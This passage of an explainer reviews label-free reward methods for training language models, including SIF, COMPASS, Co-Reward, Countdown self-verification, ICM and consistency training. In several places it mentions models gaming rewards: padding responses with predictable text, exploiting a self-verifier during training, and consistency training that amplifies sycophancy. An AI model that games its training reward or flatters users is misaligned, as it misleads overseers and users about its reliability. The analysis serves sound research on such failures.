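If the two questions give $F$ the same inputs, $F$ must return the same rewards for both. It will therefore give the higher reward to the same answer on both, even though the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other.

Suppose a model gives one answer 80% probability and another 20% on each of 100 questions, and the favoured answer is right on 70 of them and the other answer on the remaining 30. The model's accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%. A reward that reinforces the favoured answer can raise accuracy to 70%, and one that discourages it would lower accuracy to 30%. No reward computed only from these probabilities can raise accuracy above 70%, because the probabilities are the same whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. They would also be the same if the favoured answer were right on only 30 questions, so even the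 choice to reinforce it rests on an assumption about the model.

This argument concerns only the reward. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, training on one question may still change its answers to others, for better or worse, but the reward wouldn't have distinguished wrong answers from right ones.

Real questions seldom match so exactly. The model may be less confident in parts of a wrong response than in a right one, or its answer may change when someone rewords the question. A better reward can use such differences. It can also reduce noise, such as when the less common answer wins a vote by chance, and prevent exploits such as repetition. The bonus that keeps the model from giving the same answer to every problem also prevents an exploit. None of these improvements can detect an error that the model makes confidently and consistently.

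### Requiring certainty throughout a response

Very certain tokens can hide uncertain ones in the average that Intuitor rewards. The remedy that Lu and colleagues propose, SIF (selective internal feedback), compares responses at many levels of certainty instead:

1. The model samples eight responses to a question, and a program computes self-certainty at every token.
2. For each response, the program sorts the token scores from highest to lowest and places ten windows of 100 tokens along the sorted list, from the most certain tokens to the least certain. The ten window averages form the response's profile.
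3. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages.

SIF excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens because their windows would overlap too much. It skips a question if all the remaining responses earn the same reward. When eight responses are long enough, a response must beat six of the other seven to win, so at most two can win, and sometimes none does.

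A smaller example with four windows shows what this changes:

| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 40 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 21.0 |
| Response B | 24 | 21 | 16 | 12 | 18.25 |

Intuitor would score A higher, entirely because of A's most certain tokens. B is more certain in three of the four windows, so it would win under a rule that requires three. SIF therefore rewards padding a response with highly predictable text less than Intuitor does. But if A were wrong and more certain than B in every window, both methods would still reward A.

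Lu and colleagues trained three models on the MATH training problems for one pass (115 steps) and averaged their accuracy over 12 tests of mathematics and science:

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Intuitor | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| TTRL | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| SIF | 26.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| GRPO with answer key | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

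The SIF scores come from the last checkpoint, while the other trained models had the advantage of being scored at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. That makes SIF's lead over Intuitor more convincing, since SIF didn't need labels to decide when to stop training. On Llama, though, a plain majority vote did better than SIF.

The ablations suggest that the profile matters mainly in longer training. In one, Lu and colleagues dropped the windows and the length rule, and rewarded every response whose average self-certainty exceeded that of at least three quarters of the others. After 40 steps of test-time training, this version averaged 46.8% on five benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for full SIF. With eight responses, that rule rewards the two with the highest averages. Lu and colleagues also tested this top-two rule on the MATH training problems, apparently without noting that it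 was the same. There, Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy peaked at 75.9% at step 20, fell to 65.5% by step 40, and ended at 6.1%. Full SIF was still at 76.4% at step 40.

Training on fewer responses doesn't explain the difference. When Lu and colleagues kept Intuitor's reward but randomly discarded 40% of the responses, accuracy still fell from 72.7% to 15.1%. The length rule doesn't seem to be enough either. In a separate comparison, adding it to Intuitor raised final accuracy from 62.7% to 65.2%, while SIF finished at 72.7%.

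SIF also became less accurate during training, though the drop was much smaller. On Qwen3 1.7B, the accuracy of its sampled responses fell from 75.2% in the middle of training to 71.1% at the end. By then, the responses that SIF kept for training were about two points more accurate than the full batch, so the filter removed some errors. The more important comparison would be between winning and losing responses to the same question.

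### How SIF could beat an answer key

On both Qwen models, SIF scored higher than GRPO with the answer key. Lu and colleagues don't explain this surprising result. GRPO's reward always reflects whether an answer matches the key, so SIF's advantage probably comes from other parts of the training.

The answer key may have provided fewer updates. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight responses will be right in 43% of groups, and an answer-key reward has no effect on those groups. SIF can still favor some of these correct responses over others and make the model more decisive. In a run of only 115 steps, this could bring out more of what the model already knows. Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B had plenty of room for that kind of gain. It started at 33.0% on GSM8K, and every method raised it to about 76% or higher, which looks more like a change in how it answers than new mathematical ability.

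The individual scores for Qwen3 1.7B suggest another explanation. After training with SIF, the model scored higher on a set of olympiad problems than after training with the answer key (46.7% to 40.5%), but lower on GSM8K (83.6% to 88.2%), where it did worse than before training. Intuitor showed the same pattern, with 44.3% on the olympiad problems and 82.9% on GSM8K. The cause may be the reduced rechecking that Zhang and colleagues saw in this model under the same 3,072-token limit. Less rechecking would help most on hard problems and could lower accuracy on easy ones.

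SIF may also favour sounder reasoning, which an answer key can't do because it checks only final answers. Training GRPO for longer would test the first explanation, and a larger token limit would test the second. On Llama, where neither explanation applies strongly, training with the answer key gave better results. The results come from single runs on models of at most 3 billion parameters, so they don't show that self-certainty is generally a better training signal than correct answers.

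SIF may do slightly more than make common answers more common. In separate runs of test-time training, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B's average pass@1 on seven benchmarks rose by 13.2 points and its pass@8 by 4.8. For a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the gains were 6.3 and 3.9 points. Eight attempts are too few to show which problems a model can solve at all, but the models had not lost the variety in their answers that makes eight attempts useful.

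### Weighted votes

Tang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, start from a majority vote and adjust it with token probabilities. Their method, COMPASS, measures the gap $d_t$ between the two most probable tokens at each step. A response's confidence depends on how steady this gap is:

$$c_i = \exp\bigl(-\text{std}_t(d_t)\bigr)$$

Each response then votes with weight $c_i$. The answer with the largest total becomes the label $y^*$, and responses that match it earn

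$$R_{\text{answer}} = \frac{\max_{i:\,a_i=y^*} c_i}{\max_i c_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the answer in response $i$. Tang and colleagues call this ratio credibility. It is 1 if the most confident response supports the winning answer, and lower if that response disagrees. With a best confidence of 0.80 among supporters and 0.90 among dissenters, supporters earn 0.89.

The weighting has a limited effect because $d_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation therefore can't exceed 0.5, so $c_i$ lies between 0.61 and 1, and the largest possible ratio between two weights is 1.65. A five-to-three vote has a ratio of 1.67, so confidence can overturn only closer votes. The formula also measures how steady the gap is across tokens and ignores its size, so a response with an equally small gap at every token gets a confidence of 1.

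COMPASS adds a second reward for the reasoning itself. It averages the gap over all steps, with more weight on steps where entropy $h_t$ is high:

$$R_{\text{path}} = \sum_t w_t\, d_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{h_t}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

This is meant to reward decisiveness where the model faces a real choice. But routine tokens are so numerous that they can still dominate the reward. Suppose a response has 950 tokens with zero entropy and a gap of 1, and 50 tokens with an entropy of 2 and a gap of 0.2. The uncertain tokens get 28% of the weight, and the path reward is 0.78. If the model adds 1,000 tokens of predictable padding, the uncertain tokens' weight falls to 16% and the reward rises to 0.87, so the model can still exploit the reward through repetition.

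The two rewards can also interact badly in GRPO. Credibility is the same for every response to a question, so GRPO would cancel it if the answer reward were used alone. Once COMPASS adds the path reward, lower credibility shrinks the vote's share of the total and gives relatively more influence to the path reward, which is another measure of the model's confidence. Tang and colleagues report consistent gains across several reasoning tasks and models, but the formulas do not protect against a wrong answer that most responses reach decisively.

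COSE (2026) applies a similar idea to self-judgement, giving less weight to judgements the model is less confident in. This should help when the model is less confident in its wrong judgements than in its right ones. But if it is 90% sure of a wrong judgement and 60% sure of a right one, the right one gets less weight.

### Asking the question another way

Co-Reward gets its extra evidence from a paraphrase of the question. In He and colleagues' formula for it, a response earns one point if its answer matches the majority answer to the original question, and another if it matches the majority answer to the rephrased one.

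Suppose five of eight responses to the original question answer 12 and the other three answer 15. If 12 also wins on the paraphrase, the rewards are 2 and 0, and GRPO makes the same update as it would for an ordinary vote. If 15 wins on the paraphrase, every response earns one point and the question has no effect on training. A disagreement between the two wordings therefore works as a warning, and the method abstains without having to decide which vote to trust. (Any third answer would still earn nothing and lose probability.)

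Comparing the votes on two wordings of a question can expose an answer that depends on a misleading phrase, or a vote that went to the wrong answer by chance. It is much less useful for catching a misconception. If a model has learned that a mile is 1.5 kilometres, it will convert 10 miles to 15 kilometres however the question is phrased, and both votes will agree.

### Who checks the sums in Countdown?

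To get past the limits of certainty and agreement, He and colleagues recommend tasks in which checking an answer is easier than finding one. They test the idea on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines the given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. For example, given 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, the player could answer 25 + 3 × 7. With four numbers, there are 24 orders, 64 choices of operators and 5 ways to place the brackets, which gives 7,680 expressions to search (many of them equivalent), while checking one expression takes three operations.

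Qwen3 1.7B Base and Qwen3 4B Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles and tested on another 1,000. The experiment compared three rewards: self-verification, mean log-probability (called trajectory-level entropy in the paper), and an oracle that gave the true result. Self-verification led to much higher accuracy than log-probability on both models.

It matters a great deal whether the model or a program did the checking in He and colleagues' self-verification run. The model almost certainly judged its own solutions, while a scoring program supplied the oracle reward and the measurements. He and colleagues describe the model writing a solution, reading a checking prompt, and returning true or false. The reward's accuracy also fell partway through training, and the result depended on the wording of the prompt, neither of which could happen if a program had computed the reward. Some doubt remains because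 they class self-verification as an external reward, and compare external rewards to compilers and proof checkers, which don't become less reliable as the model changes. They also mention using a scoring program, in a sentence that could apply to all three runs.

Self-verification is therefore an internal reward as this literature usually defines it, and is closely related to P(True). But the rule it applies came from people who knew exactly what makes a solution correct and stated it in the prompt: use only the given numbers, use each exactly once, and reach the target. The model only had to apply these tests, which is easier than finding a solution or judging an argument in a field that has no such tests.

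This also shows that the indistinguishability argument applies only to rewards computed from the answers to one question. Asking the model to evaluate 25 + 3 × 7 is a different question, and the reply can reveal an error that the distribution of answers to the first question didn't. If the model also gets the evaluation wrong, with the same confidence, its answers to the second question won't reveal the error either.

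The reward's accuracy dropped at around step 200, when, according to He and colleagues, the model was trying to exploit the verifier. It then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true success rate kept rising. They conclude that the reward resists hacking. The recovery is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because rising success could produce it even if the judge got no better. A judge that approves everything is right whenever the solution is right, so if the model solves 70% of puzzles, that judge's reward accuracy is 0.7. The continued rise in true success is stronger evidence, because a judge that approved everything would give GRPO nothing to learn from.

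The model's ability to follow instructions was important. He and colleagues tried two checking prompts. One was a short list of tests, and the other also told the model to reject anything that wasn't a valid expression and not to look for its own solution. Qwen3 1.7B Base improved only with the second prompt, while the instruction-trained version improved with both. The instruction-trained version started above 60% accuracy, already higher than the base model's final accuracy, and rose to over 80%.

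Self-verification has no practical use in Countdown itself, because a few lines of code can check every answer perfectly. The experiment is useful as a model of tasks whose rules people can state in words but can't easily turn into a program.

### Signals from outside the model

If a program checks the answers, training no longer depends on the model's judgement of them. Examples from He and colleagues include LADDER, which has a model find integrals and checks them numerically at sampled points, and AlphaProof, which learned from millions of mathematical problems translated into a formal language where software can verify each proof. Such a checker is reliable only for what it checks. Code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and a formal proof may establish a slightly different statement from the one intended.

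When there is nothing to run, ordinary text can provide the signal. RPT, a method from the same survey, rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of an existing document after reasoning about it. RLP rewards a chain of reasoning according to how much it improves the prediction of the text that follows. DuPO gives the model a second task that reverses the first, in which it must recover the original input from its own output, such as translating a sentence into French and then back.

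All three can catch confident errors, because the document or the original input doesn't depend on the model's output. But they don't measure correctness itself. A document may contain the same misconception as the model, in which case RPT would reward it. A round trip can also succeed despite a mistake in the middle. If a model always translates "library" as *librairie*, the French for bookshop, and translates *librairie* back as "library", it reconstructs the original perfectly.

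### Labels that fit together

Some questions have neither a mechanical check nor a useful reference text. Deciding which of two replies is more helpful, or whether a claim about history is true, may depend entirely on judgement. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for such cases. It searches for labels that fit together across many questions, instead of trusting the model's answer to each one.

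The method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a labelled dataset $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\ D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\bigr) - I(D)$$

The first term measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ from all the other labelled examples. The second, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same mathematics problem both labelled "correct". The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, labelling every example "correct" could score very well, because a constant label is easy to predict.

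Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM starts with a few random labels and improves them gradually. At each step it adds or changes a label, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps the result only if the score rises. It then fine-tunes the model on the final labels. Wen and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model did as well as one trained on correct labels in three tasks: checking solutions to GSM8K problems, judging answers to TruthfulQA (a test built around common misconceptions), and choosing between assistant replies. It also did better than one trained on crowdworkers' labels.

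These results show that a model may have a usable concept of truth or helpfulness that its individual answers don't reliably express. However, the most coherent labelling may not be the true one. For example, a dataset of claims could be labelled by what is true or by what most people believe. Both labellings might be free of contradictions, and ICM would select whichever the model could predict more easily. Wen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the model made that preference stand out from other possible preferences.

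*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) argues that the usual test sets make such methods look too good, because they tend to have balanced labels, well-defined answers, and no feature more prominent than truth. The paper tests techniques on datasets that each lack one of these properties, and finds none that performs reliably well on any of the challenges. Combining methods helped only partly. We should expect data to lack these properties in a field where nobody knows the answers, since nobody can balance the labels or remove the questions that have no answer.

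### Making consistency the objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to train for consistency much more broadly. They argue that ordinary training scores each response separately, while many failures appear only when several responses are compared. For example, a model may call an argument strong when the user likes it and weak when the user dislikes it, though each reply could look reasonable alone.

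They define a consistency function for a group of prompts $x_{1:n}$ and the responses $y_{1:n}$:

$$\phi(x_{1:n},y_{1:n}) = \mathbb{1}\bigl[R(x_{1:n}) \rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\bigr] - 1$$

$R$ is the relation between the prompts, and $S$ is the relation the responses should have as a result. The function is 0 if the responses satisfy this rule and −1 if they don't. For the two users, $R$ holds when the prompts differ only in the opinion expressed, and $S$ holds when the replies mean the same thing. For a pair of contradictory claims, $S$ would require the model not to call both true. The same form covers self-description, where a model's account of its own behaviour should match what it does, and self-improvement, where its behaviour should match its own evaluation of what is good.

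Such relations can reveal errors that confidence can't. If the model converts 10 miles to 15 kilometres but 16 kilometres to 10 miles, at least one answer must be wrong, however confident the model is in each. The contradiction doesn't show which one, so training could remove it by correcting the first answer or by making the second wrong. If the model uses 1.5 kilometres per mile in both directions, its answers are wrong but don't contradict each other. The indistinguishability argument then applies to whole systems of belief, because a reward for coherence scores a coherent false system as highly as a coherent true one.

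One objection that Pres and colleagues discuss is that consistency training may only move the difficulty from specifying good answers to specifying good relations. They reply that it is easier to recognise a contradiction than to write responses that avoid one, and that language models can recognise contradictions at scale. This is plausible for plain contradictions, but it again relies on a model as the judge, along with any misconceptions that judge shares with the model being trained.

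A model could also become consistent by saying as little as possible, since vague answers rarely contradict each other. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues suggest combining consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. Training for helpfulness again requires human preferences or correct answers. Limiting the model's movement only slows the drift, much like the KL penalty in other kinds of self-training.

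They leave open how much consistency might reduce accuracy on tasks that call for flexibility, and argue that a more predictable model could be worth some loss of accuracy in high-stakes use. Another risk is that a model can become more consistent in a bad behavior. For example, a model that flatters most users can become more consistent by flattering all of them. They cite work by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models that researchers had built to study sycophancy.

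Pres and colleagues use calibration as one of their case studies. They acknowledge that, unlike their earlier examples, it needs an outside source of truth, which consistency can't provide.
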